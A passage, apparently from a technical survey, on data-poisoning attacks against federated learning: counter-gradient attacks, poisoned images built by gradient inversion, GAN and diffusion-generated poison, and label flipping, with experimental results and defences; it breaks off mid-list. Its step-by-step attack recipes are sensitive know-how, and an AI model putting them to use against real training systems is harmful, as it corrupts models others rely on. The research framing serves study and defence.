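Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this case with a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, ten honest clients and an attacker that wanted every class relabelled as the next one. The gradient attack on the last layer succeeded. When they converted it into a data attack, however, they submitted labelled embeddings without constructing the images, which they acknowledge isn't quite data poisoning. In split learning, submitting such embeddings would amount to forging activations. They cite work on reconstructing images from embeddings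 as evidence that constructing the images is at least sometimes possible.

### The counter-gradient attack

To build its dataset, the attacker in the example had to know that the honest gradients at −3 add up to −32.8. It can find this out by first running a gradient attack. In the counter-gradient attack, the client recovers the honest clients' total from the previous round, G_prev, by the subtraction described earlier. It then sends

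g = (w − t)/η − G_prev,

where t is the target and η the learning rate. If the honest clients sent exactly G_prev again, the server's next step would land on t. They actually send a new total G, so the step leads to

w_new = t − η·(G − G_prev).

The error depends only on how much the honest total has changed since the previous round. In the example, η = 0.01 and the global model starts at 1.1. In the first round, the attacker has no estimate and sends 410. The global model jumps to −3 and then moves to −2.67, −3.03, −2.97 and −3.00, while the forged gradient settles at 32.8.

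Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that this attack always reaches its target under squared L2 if the losses are convex and smooth, the honest clients fully refit their models in each round, and the learning rate is small enough. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the model moves. The learning rate can be at most 1/(3L), where L is the constant for the honest clients' combined loss. In the example, L is 8, so any rate up to 1/24 (about 0.042) works.

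A client that never forges gradients can't learn the limit in this way. It might estimate the honest gradients at the target from auxiliary data, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. An attacker with a poor estimate will build the wrong dataset.

In a personalised system, people use the clients' own models, so the attacker may care more about those than about the global model. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a variant that pushes the global model past the target so that the other clients' models reach the target on average, and it was also effective.

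### One data point in linear regression

For linear regression under squared L2, a single poisoned example is enough to hit the target exactly. Let G be the sum of the honest gradients at the target t. The attacker's model has to be v = t + G/(2λ), and the example

input x = G, label y = G·v + 1

trains it to that value. (The published formula subtracts the 1, but the gradients cancel only if it is added.) In the running example, G = −32.8 and v = −19.4, so the attacker submits an input of −32.8 with the label 637.32. Its model then predicts 636.32, and the error of −1 times the input gives a gradient of +32.8. This exactly offsets the regulariser's pull of −32.8 towards the global model.

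The poisoned point has to outweigh all the honest clients, so it grows with the number of users N. Its input grows in proportion to N because G is a sum over those clients. The attacker's model also grows in proportion to N, so the label, which is roughly the product of the input and the model, grows with N². With eight honest clients instead of four, and the same mix of models, the input doubles to −65.6 and the label rises to about 2,349.

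Farhadkhani and colleagues note that simple outlier detection could flag such an input, but that the attacker can replace it with about N² examples whose inputs are of ordinary size. Dividing both the input and the label by 32.8 makes the squared error 32.8² times smaller, so the attacker needs about 1,076 copies to restore the original effect. Each copy has an input of −1 and a label of 19.43. These labels are still far outside the range of honest labels and grow in proportion to N.

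If extreme labels are acceptable, a single example with an input of −1 and a label of 52.2 has the same effect, because only the product of the input and the prediction error has to equal 32.8. The N² figure therefore applies to one way of splitting up the point and is not a minimum for every attack.

### Shifting every digit by one

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST with a linear classifier. Ten honest clients had 6,000 images each, and one attacker aimed for a model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 labeled as 0. Under squared L2, the counter-gradient attack brought the global model to this target. The researchers used Adam and a decreasing learning rate, so the attack also worked outside the conditions of the convergence proof.

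They then converted the result into a made-up model and that model into data. For the data, they chose images to which the attacker's model gave nearly equal probabilities for all ten digits. These images lie close to the boundaries between classes, so their labels give a lot of information about where the boundaries are. Labelling random images would also have worked in principle but might have taken a great many. With 2,000 of the chosen images against 60,000 honest ones, the poisoned data produced the fully relabelled model.

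The attack used one poisoned point for every 30 honest images, but many of the poisoned points had pixel values outside the valid range for MNIST, and each carried a probability for every digit instead of a single label. To express these probabilities with ordinary labels, an attacker could submit each image many times with different labels. This would take at least 20,000 examples for every digit to appear once per image.

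Farhadkhani and colleagues also started training close to the expected poisoned minimum, because convergence was slow. The experiment therefore confirms the minimum's location, which is informative because a strictly convex problem has only one minimum, but it provides little evidence about how many rounds an attacker would have to wait. When they forced the pixels into the valid range, the attack needed roughly 100,000 points, and they ran that version against only two honest clients.

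### Removing the square

The counter-gradient attack failed on MNIST when Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced squared L2 with plain L2. Under squared L2, a client's pull on the global model is 2λ times the distance between the client's model and the global one, so a client with an extreme model has a very large influence. Under plain L2, the pull is at most λ.

In one dimension, plain L2 makes the global model the median of the clients' models, so the attacker in the example can't pull it below 1.0. In higher dimensions, the global model is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models.

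The equivalence theorem also covers plain L2, so it is consistent with the defence. Poisoned data can still do whatever a permitted forged gradient can, but both can do much less. Because the limit is built into the training objective, it applies to poisoned data without anyone inspecting the data.

Still, the experiment tested only one attack, probably not the best one. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that if the counter-gradient attack converges under smooth L2 without reaching its target, the attacker ends up pushing straight towards the target with full force. Earlier work had shown that clients can gain slightly by misreporting their preferences to a geometric median, so a more strategic attacker could probably do somewhat better.

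### What no learning algorithm can guarantee

Farhadkhani and colleagues derived two limits for poisoned data that apply to every algorithm, including those with robust aggregators. They defined the error as the distance between the global model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models, and compared it with the largest disagreement between any two honest clients. An algorithm achieves a constant C if its error is never more than C times that disagreement, apart from a term that vanishes with enough data.

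No algorithm achieves any constant if at least half the users are malicious. Suppose half the users submit data for a model at −1 and the other half for a model at 1. The algorithm can't tell which half is honest, and no answer is close to both −1 and 1.

With F malicious users among N, and F less than half, C must be at least F/(N − F). For 2 attackers among 10 users, this is 2/8 = 0.25. Suppose eight users submit data for a model at 0 and two for a model at 1:

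- If the two users at 1 are malicious, the eight honest users agree perfectly, so the algorithm must return 0.
- If two of the users at 0 are malicious, the honest group consists of six at 0 and two at 1, with an average of 0.25.

The data is the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to return 0 in both and is off by 0.25 in the second. That error is a quarter of the largest disagreement between honest models in the second case, which is 1. The definition uses squared distances, so its ratio is 1/16. If the honest models were 4 apart, the unavoidable error would be 1. With four attackers among ten, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.67 of the largest honest disagreement.

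Farhadkhani and colleagues present these limits as consequences of the equivalence, since others had already proved similar limits for forged gradients. But the argument above does not depend on forged gradients or convexity. In the second case, the malicious users submit ordinary data for a model that other people sincerely prefer. The limits are harder to interpret for neural networks, though, because two networks can behave identically even when their parameters are far apart.

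El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply a similar bound to very large models. If one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters, the squared error can't be guaranteed to stay below about 10⁶. Spread over all the parameters, that is an error of only about 0.001 each, while the honest values may differ by around 1. They also note that learning can resist poisoning if honest users form a majority and all draw enough data from the same distribution, which makes differences between users' data the main obstacle.

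Later work extends this comparison beyond convex losses. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied smooth losses whose gradient is large whenever the loss is well above its minimum, which includes some non-convex ones. With f of n clients poisoned, they proved that no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

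(f/n)·ζ²/μ,

where ζ² measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ from one another and μ how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises. They then showed that a trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of the same order even against forged gradients. For these losses, a server that defends against forgers gives up at most a constant factor in its worst-case error compared with one that worries only about poisoned data.

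The same paper compares poison concentrated in a few clients with poison spread over all of them. If an attacker corrupts a tenth of all the data by taking over a tenth of the clients, the error is of order 0.1·ζ²/μ. If the attacker instead corrupts a tenth of every client's data, σ², the variation between examples within a client, replaces ζ². Taking over whole clients is therefore more harmful when clients differ from one another more than examples within a client do.

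All these results concern how well the model fits the honest clients' data or preferences. Forged gradients may still do more damage than poisoned data to generalisation, the model's performance on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) gives bounds on this harm that scale with f/(n − f) for poisoned data but with √κ for forged gradients, where κ measures how far attackers can distort the aggregation rule. The bounds indicate that weak poisoning attacks can't be the whole reason earlier experiments found forged gradients more damaging.

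## Crafting poisoned inputs against neural networks

The equivalence between forged gradients and poisoned data requires a convex loss, so the evidence for neural networks must come from experiments. Early experiments suggested that poisoned data did very little harm in federated learning.

### A thousand copies of one picture

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothes and shoes. Ten clients each held a random share of the pictures and took part in every round. One malicious client tried to make the global model misclassify a single chosen picture, for example a sandal as a sneaker. It added as many as 1,000 copies of the picture to its data with the false label, either exact or with slight random noise. The global model never learned the false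 label, although earlier work on centralised training had needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues blamed averaging, which shrinks one client's update to a tenth of its size. When the malicious client instead trained on the false label and multiplied its update by ten, the global model gave the wrong answer with high confidence within a few rounds. The multiplied update is forged, since honest training on the client's data would not have produced it.

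Dilution is an obstacle, but probably not the only reason the copies failed. Once the client's local model has learned the false label, the loss and gradient on every copy are close to zero, so more copies add almost nothing to the update.

The test covered one client in ten, one target picture and unoptimised copies, but not attacks on the model's overall accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues left out clean-label poisoning partly because it requires the global parameters at training time. They thought a federated client lacks these, but the client receives them at the start of each round. Even so, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a 2026 review, still relays the broader conclusion that aggregation can make dirty-label poisoning "substantially ineffective".

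### Attainable gradients

Whether better poison could do more depends on the attainable gradients. For a model with parameters w, these are

A(w) = { ∇L(w; x, y) : (x, y) is a permitted example },

where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to w. A client that submits several examples contributes the average of several members of this set. A forger can send any list of d numbers, where d is the number of parameters.

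The network in Bouaziz and colleagues' main experiments had about 1.6 million parameters, while each CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from one of ten classes) has 3,072 values. An attacker would therefore need about 520 images to have as many adjustable values as the network has parameters, and even then many gradients would be impossible to produce.

The last layer of their network shows why. It turns 64 activations into scores for ten classes, so it has 640 weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each weight is one activation multiplied by one prediction error. That error is the predicted probability of a class minus its correct value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. An attacker who forges the gradient can choose all 640 entries separately, whereas the entries produced by a single image are determined by 64 activations and ten errors,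 each error between −1 and 1.

Matching gradients exactly is hard even for attackers with a lot of freedom. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* examined attempts to disguise which dataset a model was trained on by finding different examples that produce the same gradients. The gradients were close but not identical, and the difference was enough for a verifier to detect the substitution. A poisoner needs less precision, because nobody compares its gradient with a reference copy.

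The share of training data that is poisoned also limits what an attacker can achieve. For centralised training, Lu, Kamath and Yu derived a threshold for this share, below which certain target parameters are unreachable. The threshold concerns the final parameters, whereas the attainable gradients describe what a client can do in a single step.

### Turning a malicious gradient into images

Bouaziz and colleagues borrowed their method from privacy attacks. In gradient inversion, an attacker who has seen the gradient from a private training image starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same gradient. The result can resemble the private image. A poisoner runs the same search with a malicious gradient as the target. The poisoner has no guarantee that any image will produce that gradient, whereas in gradient inversion a solution must exist because a real image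 produced the target.

At every training step, the attacker does the following:

1. It reads the current weights and computes gradients on its auxiliary data, which stand in for the honest gradients it cannot see.
2. It chooses a malicious gradient that would harm the model if it joined the honest ones.
3. It computes the gradient that its poisoned images produce at the current weights, compares this with the malicious gradient, and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer.
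4. After each adjustment, it clips any pixel value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. It submits the images with their labels. The learner computes their gradients correctly and updates the model, and the attacker starts again with the new weights.

The one-parameter model from the beginning illustrates the search. It predicts w·x, and at w = 3 an example with input x and label 0 has the gradient 6x². An attacker that wants a gradient of 30 would raise x to about 2.24. If inputs may not exceed 2, clipping reduces x to 2, and the closest available gradient is 24. If the model then takes a step on this example alone with learning rate 0.05, w falls to 1.8 and the same example produces a gradient of only 14.4. Poisoned inputs made for one set of weights no longer produce the intended gradient once the weights change, so the attacker makes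 new ones at every step.

### Three gradients to imitate

The attacker also has to decide which malicious gradient to aim for. Let g_a be the average gradient on the auxiliary data, g_p the average gradient of the poison, and α the poison's share of the batch. If the attacker's estimate is right, a plain mean gives the combined gradient

g_c = (1 − α)·g_a + α·g_p.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried three goals and gave the image search a quantity to minimise for each. The cosine in the table ranges from 1 when two gradients point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions.

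| Attack | Goal | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Make the model step uphill, so that the loss rises | cos(g_c, g_a) |
| Orthogonal gradient | Make the step sideways, so that training stalls | cos(g_c, g_a)² |
| Little is Enough | Shift every entry of the gradient by a multiple of its normal variation | ‖g_p − (g_a − z·σ)‖² |

For gradient ascent to reverse the combined gradient at α = 1%, g_p must point the opposite way to g_a and be more than 99 times as long. At 10% it must be more than nine times as long, and at 20% more than four times. The orthogonal attack has to cancel the honest gradient, so it needs a g_p almost as long. An attacker who forges gradients can multiply them by any factor, but one who poisons data has to find valid images that produce a gradient this large.

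Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced Little is Enough in 2019 as a forged-gradient attack on robust aggregators. It exploits disagreement among honest gradients. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the standard deviation σ of the honest gradients and submits their mean minus zσ. In the earlier five-client example, the four honest values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. With z = 1, the attacker sends about 0.85, which is closer to the mean than the lowest honest value.

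A shift of this size matters because it affects every parameter and always has the same sign, so it accumulates over many steps while the noise in honest gradients largely cancels out.

Shifting the mean honest gradient by z standard deviations in every parameter also defeats rules that look for distant gradients. Let V be the sum of the squared standard deviations over all parameters. Two honest gradients typically differ by a squared distance of 2V, but an honest gradient and the attacker's differ by (1 + z²)·V. For z = 0.8 this is 1.64V, so the malicious gradient is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. Multi-Krum, for example, keeps the updates nearest to their neighbours, so it will tend to keep the malicious one.

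At each step, Bouaziz and colleagues tested several values of z on the auxiliary data and chose the one that moved the aggregated gradient furthest. Multi-Krum discards the poison if z is too large. A plain mean discards nothing, so a larger z always moves the result further, and the attack is limited mainly by the gradients the images can produce.

### Results with plain averaging and Multi-Krum

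The first experiment of Bouaziz and colleagues used a much simpler task, in which a small network classified points in a square by whether exactly one of their two coordinates exceeded 0.5. They trained it on 1,000 points, then took one more training step with many copies of a single poisoned point added. With the most harmful point they could find, 10% poison brought the network's accuracy close to that of random guessing, but at 0.5% a single step was not enough. They acknowledge that this is an easy target, because the task has only two classes and flipping a label has a large effect.

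A convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with four runs per setting, each using new starting weights and a new split of the data. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a plain mean, all three forged-gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing, when 1% of the gradients were malicious.

With 1% poisoned images, the gradient ascent and orthogonal goals slowed training slightly at most. The Little is Enough goal made three of the four runs diverge, meaning training broke down completely, and every poisoned image had valid pixel values. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning. The final version of their paper acknowledges an earlier claim to the same result, but that attack required at least 80% poisoned data and did less damage.

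The difference between the goals is consistent with the arithmetic above. At 1%, valid images would have to produce a gradient 99 times as long as the honest one to reverse it. The cosine also gives the image search little guidance at first, because it hardly changes while the honest gradient dominates the total. Little is Enough gives the search a specific gradient to match, and even a partial match pushes the model in a consistent direction.

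Multi-Krum made the attack harder but did not stop it. Bouaziz and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, and Little is Enough still drastically reduced accuracy with 5% poisoned images. They also recorded how often the rule accepted the poison:

| Attack | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
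| Little is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

At 20%, the poison exceeds what the rule was set to tolerate, so high acceptance there is weak evidence that the poison is well crafted. Below 10%, Multi-Krum removed nearly all of the gradient-ascent poison but kept nearly all of the poison from Little is Enough. But acceptance did not guarantee damage. Even when attackers forged their gradients, Little is Enough left the network with a best accuracy of 41.7% at 1% poison, compared with 15.0% at 5% poison.

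In these experiments, Multi-Krum compared the gradients of single examples. In federated learning it compares clients' updates, each averaged over many examples. When clients have similar data, these updates vary much less than single-example gradients, so Little is Enough can make only smaller changes without being detected. Large differences between clients' data partly restore the variation and allow larger changes. The acceptance rates in the table therefore may not carry over to a federated server.

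### Adam, transformers and tighter limits on images

Training with Adam made a larger difference than using Multi-Krum. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a sudden large gradient cannot move the model very far. Under Adam, the convolutional network's validation accuracy peaked at 67.1% after 4 epochs without poison. With 1% poison, it still peaked above 66% in all three attacks, one or two epochs later. With 20% poison, it peaked at 62.1% after 22 epochs for Little is Enough and at 61.2% after 34 epochs for gradient ascent.

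A learner who stops at the best epoch would therefore lose about five or six percentage points if an attacker supplied a fifth of every batch. The delay is more serious, because training takes several times as long, which is expensive for a large model.

Adam did not give the same protection against forged gradients. With 1% of gradients forged, all three attacks still reduced the network's accuracy to about 10%. Adam rescales each step, which limits what an attacker gains from a large gradient, but an attacker who forges gradients can also choose their direction exactly. The poisoned images probably did not produce gradients close enough to the malicious direction to do the same damage.

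Bouaziz and colleagues used Adam to train a very small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacks needed more poison and were less successful than on the convolutional network. With enough poison, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack still reduced the transformer to guessing, while Little is Enough only slowed its training. So Adam does not rule out an availability attack, and the most effective goal depends on the network.

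Little is Enough did less harm as the limits on the images tightened, from allowing any numbers, to only ordinary image files, to only small changes to a real image. By its published definition, the last limit let an image change by only 32 brightness steps in total across all 3,072 values, so an attacker can do little beyond choosing real images and their labels. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that early stopping limited the damage by keeping the version of the model from before its accuracy collapsed.

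### Is poisoned data as severe as forged gradients?

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning covers the same range of severity as gradient attacks. This is right about the worst case, since both can reduce a network to guessing, but forged gradients did so more reliably. They succeeded at 1% in every run with a plain mean, under either training algorithm, whereas poisoned images succeeded in three runs out of four with one attack and one training algorithm. Bouaziz and colleagues also report that poisoned data had the lower success rate.

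The attacker also had unusually good access. It had the current weights and well-matched auxiliary data, and it added fresh poison to every batch. In the journal version, Bouaziz and colleagues call this "an impractical threat model for now".

A federated client is in a better position than an attacker who plants images on the web and waits for a company to collect them, because the protocol gives the client the current weights and lets it change its data in every round it joins.

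Other parts of the experiment fit federated learning less well. The poison only had to work for a single gradient step, but a client under FedAvg usually takes many. The first local step changes the client's weights and therefore the poison's gradient, as in the one-parameter example. The server may also pick the client only occasionally, and the client's data may not be representative of other clients' data.

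Inverted gradients are most useful to an attacker that controls the data but not the training code, for example because the code runs in protected software or the server computes the gradients itself. A client that can read the weights and run a heavy optimisation in every round may well be able to forge its update, which is simpler and works better.

### Matching a direction over several local steps

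Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a related method with real FedAvg rounds and five local passes through the data. Their narrower goal was to make the global model classify every handwritten 1 as a 7 without changing how it classifies other digits. Malicious clients first relabel their 1s as 7s, train on the result in private, and average their models to get a target model w_t. The relabelled images are not the final poison.

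The attacker then takes pictures of 7s, keeps their correct labels and alters the pixels to minimise

1 − cos(w − w_t, G),

where w is the current global model and G is the sum of the gradients that the altered pictures produce. Training moves a model against its gradient, so a gradient that points from the target to the current model moves the model towards the target. The method matches only a direction, which is easier than matching a complete gradient, and the overall movement towards w_t is a better guide for several local steps than the gradient of one batch.

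The attack still needed many fake clients. Of 50 clients, 20 were malicious, and each created five sybils, fake clients that train on the poisoned pictures and submit the results. There were therefore 100 sybils and only 30 honest clients, although each malicious client altered only 32 pictures. Zhu and colleagues ran the attack during the last 50 rounds. With data spread very unevenly across clients, it changed the intended class in 92.4% of cases on MNIST, 80.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.7% on CIFAR-10.

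A version that ignored the other classes when setting its direction had higher success rates on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it harmed the other classes much more and so would be easier to notice. The main attack kept the pictures' correct labels but did not limit how far the pixels could change. A person might not recognise a 7 in the altered pictures, so this is a weaker form of clean-label poisoning than usual.

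### Synthesising poison with the global model

In a generative attack, the client trains a second network to produce new examples, then follows the normal training procedure on them without aiming for a particular gradient. Many of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, turns random noise into images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning which images the discriminator accepts as real.

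PoisonGAN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, used the global model as the discriminator. This gives the client a way to imitate data it does not have, because the global model has learned from everyone's data. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) sets out the same mechanism step by step, in its case for an attack on privacy:

1. The client downloads the global model and copies its parameters into the discriminator.
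2. It holds the discriminator fixed and trains the generator to make images like those of a chosen class.
3. It gives the generated images a false label and adds them to its local data.
4. It trains on the mixture in the normal way and uploads the update.

The client repeats this in later rounds, so the generator improves along with the global model. The goal of the privacy attack is a generator that reproduces another client's private class. A poisoner instead uses the mislabelled images to attack a class even if it holds few or no examples of it, which simple relabelling cannot do. The client needs only the global model it already receives, and does not have to estimate anyone's gradient.

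However, the quality of the poison depends on the global model. Early in training the model is a poor guide, and an image it assigns to a particular class may not look like that class to a person. The more fundamental weakness is that mislabelled images push the client's model away from those of honest clients. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates PoisonGAN's stealth as low for this reason.

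Later attacks tried harder to look normal, and most no longer used the global model. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests its defence against VagueGAN, which generates images that look legitimate but contain harmful noise. VagueGAN weakens the contest between generator and discriminator so that the generator doesn't learn to remove the noise. But a GAN's images tend to resemble one another, which makes the client models trained on them suspiciously consistent.

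### PoiCGAN and diffusion-based poison

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, target one class of industrial images at a time. Their attack uses a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive a label. The trick lies in what the malicious client teaches the discriminator to accept:

- Real images of the source class, paired with the false target label, count as real.
- Real images of the other classes, paired with their correct labels, count as real.
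- Generated images, paired with the target label, count as fake.

PoiCGAN's generator always receives the target label, and the discriminator classifies its images as real under that label only if they resemble the source class. If the source class is rust and the target is corrosion, the generator learns to produce pictures of rust already labelled as corrosion. The client trains the discriminator on its own data, so PoiCGAN, unlike PoisonGAN, does not need the global model to generate poisoned images.

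Liu and colleagues used 20 clients, 40% of them malicious, and the server picked ten per round. From round 50 of 200 onwards, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. Across three datasets of faults on power lines, steel surfaces and material textures, the global model misclassified the source class as intended in 83.97% of cases on average. Overall accuracy averaged 85.13%, a fall of nearly nine percentage points. The attack's success rate was between 15.57 and 30.8 points higher than that of earlier attacks. The paper's abstract gives 83.97% as this improvement, but the results show that it is the success rate.

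The generator worked best when its training stopped early, but not before its images showed the features of the source class. If training continued too long, the images became nearly identical to real source-class images, and the attack turned into ordinary label flipping. The attack then succeeded less often because honest clients were training on almost the same images with the correct labels. On the texture dataset, training the GAN for 200 rounds gave an attack success rate of 80% with overall accuracy close to 90%.

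PoiCGAN also succeeded more often than three earlier attacks when the server used a defence. Its success rate was 75% under Krum on the texture images, 70% on steel surfaces under a method that adjusts the learning rate, and 56.5% on power lines under FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise. The earlier attacks reached at most 25%, 55% and 13% in the same settings. Liu and colleagues tried each defence on only one dataset, and some test sets were tiny. The power-line percentages are consistent with a source class of 23 test images, in which case PoiCGAN succeeded on 13 of them and the earlier attacks on two or three.

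PCDM replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by gradually removing noise. The malicious client can change its data but not its training procedure, and it creates the poisoned images without using the global model. During generation, it adds a poisoning vector whose mean shifts the images consistently and whose spread makes them vary. The added variety is meant to avoid the uniformity that makes GAN-generated images detectable.

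A standard diffusion model takes about 1,000 steps, too many for a phone or a sensor. Sun, Chen and colleagues add much more noise per step in their model, PCDM, and estimate that about 48 steps can be enough. This leaves some noise in the images, which suits an attacker who wants slightly flawed images. In tests on five datasets, with seven attacks and eleven defences, they report that PCDM lowered accuracy more than earlier attacks and produced fewer statistical anomalies.

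## Attacks that only change labels

Many people who can tamper with training data control only the labels. A crowd worker annotates pictures that somebody else took, and a hospital clerk may be able to edit a diagnosis but not the scan. Research on such attacks predates federated learning. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem with a limited number of flips. The best-known label attack on federated learning is simpler and relabels a whole class.

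### Relabelling a whole class

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, had each make one pass through its data, and took the plain mean of their models. Malicious clients relabelled every example of a source class as a target class, for instance every dog as a cat, and then trained normally. They needed neither knowledge of the model nor access to the training software. Goldblum and colleagues list label-flipping attacks on federated learning from as early as 2018 that relied on sybils.

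Tolpegin and colleagues measured the damage by source-class recall, the share of source-class test images that the model classifies correctly. The table shows the drop in recall, in percentage points, for three pairs of classes.

| Malicious clients | Dog → cat | Trouser → dress | Shirt → T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
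| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42 | 43.4 |

With 40% of clients malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs are one class in ten, so someone watching only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. With 10% of clients malicious, the recall of the eight classes not involved in the attack changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

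The most vulnerable pair of classes is hard to predict. The clean model misclassified dogs as cats 200 times on the test set and airplanes as birds only 16 times, but relabelling airplanes as birds often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

### How many labels have to change

Simple arithmetic suggests that flipping a minority of a class's labels should change the model's answer only for images that were already ambiguous. Suppose a model trained on everyone's data learns how often each label occurs among similar images. Among the images similar to a given one, a share p are dogs and the rest are cats. If attackers relabel a share φ of all dogs as cats, a share p(1 − φ) of the similar images are still labeled "dog", and the model still predicts "dog" as long as this exceeds one half. At φ = 10%, the prediction stays "dog" for every image with p above about 0.56. At φ = 40%, p has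 to be above 0.83.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes an experiment with an attack that only changes labels. Ten clients with differing data trained only the last layer of a network that could already recognise simple sketches with 97.5% accuracy. Malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts.

| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
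|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| All | 100% | 97.8% |

The attack failed with five malicious clients because they happened to hold few circles, but had some success with three that held most of the circles. The share of malicious clients is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength when clients hold different data. However, the setting favoured the defender, because the network had seen 403 of the 500 test circles during its original training, and the attack with three clients was still gaining slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds.

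The attack damaged Tolpegin and colleagues' networks more than the arithmetic predicts, since the networks should still have recognized some dogs with 40% of clients malicious. The researchers trained whole networks from scratch, and the server averaged only five clients at a time. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious, they make up a majority of those five in about 31% of rounds.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) is more dismissive of fixed flips. It tested a rule that turns label ℓ into 9 − ℓ and likened the result to label smoothing, which improves accuracy by spreading a little of each training label's probability over all the classes. I think this comparison goes too far, because a fixed flip puts all the probability on one wrong class, and with enough malicious clients that can erase the correct class altogether.

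### Early and late poisoning

Tolpegin and colleagues also ran the attack only before or only after round 75, by which time the model was improving more slowly. After early poisoning, recall quickly recovered to roughly the level of a clean run, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took an extra 50 to 100 rounds.

Late poisoning harmed the final model more than earlier poisoning, mainly because honest clients had no time left to undo it. Recall fell sharply in rounds with many malicious clients and recovered as soon as the server picked fewer of them, so final recall depended heavily on the last round. If that round included at least one malicious client, final recall was on average 12.08 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.46 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if every client in it was honest. With five malicious clients among 50 and five picked at random, the last round includes at least one of them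 about 42% of the time.

An attacker can improve these odds by being available when others are not. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so few honest phones take part during the day. When Tolpegin and colleagues made the server more likely to pick malicious clients than honest ones, attacks late in training by at least 10% of clients could lower recall by more than 20 points.

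*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) confirmed that poisoning late in training works better than poisoning early, but noted that an attack usually needs several rounds to take effect, so starting as late as possible is not the best plan. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared eight kinds of model and found that flipping labels only in the middle of training had little effect, while flipping them at the end or throughout had more. In the same tests, changing the model's weights directly did far more damage and reduced three types of neural network to essentially random guessing.

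### The greedy rule

Relabelling a whole class changes many labels that contribute little to the attack. The preprint *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025, since revised) works out which labels an attacker should change if it can change only a few in each round.

They derived their rule for softmax regression, which works like the last layer of a typical neural network and has a list of weights W_c for each class c. As in that layer, the gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction errors. In a batch of N examples, one example with input x contributes

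(p_c − t_c)·x / N

to the gradient for W_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and t_c is 1 if c is the example's label and 0 otherwise. The probabilities depend on the input and the weights but not on the label. Changing the label from y to c therefore adds x/N to the gradient for W_y, subtracts x/N from the gradient for W_c, and leaves everything else as it was.

The attacker picks a reference direction Δ, with one part Δ_c for each class, and tries to minimize its inner product with the batch's gradient g. The inner product is negative when the two point in broadly opposite directions. For an availability attack, Δ is the honest gradient, and the attacker wants a training step that undoes what honest clients are learning. To steer the model towards chosen weights instead, the attacker sets Δ to the target weights minus the current ones, so a low inner product means that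 training moves the weights towards the target.

Giving an example the label c contributes −(Δ_c·x)/N to the inner product. The attacker can therefore score each possible label by Δ_c·x, with a higher score meaning more harm, and proceed as follows:

1. For every example it controls, compute the score of each class.
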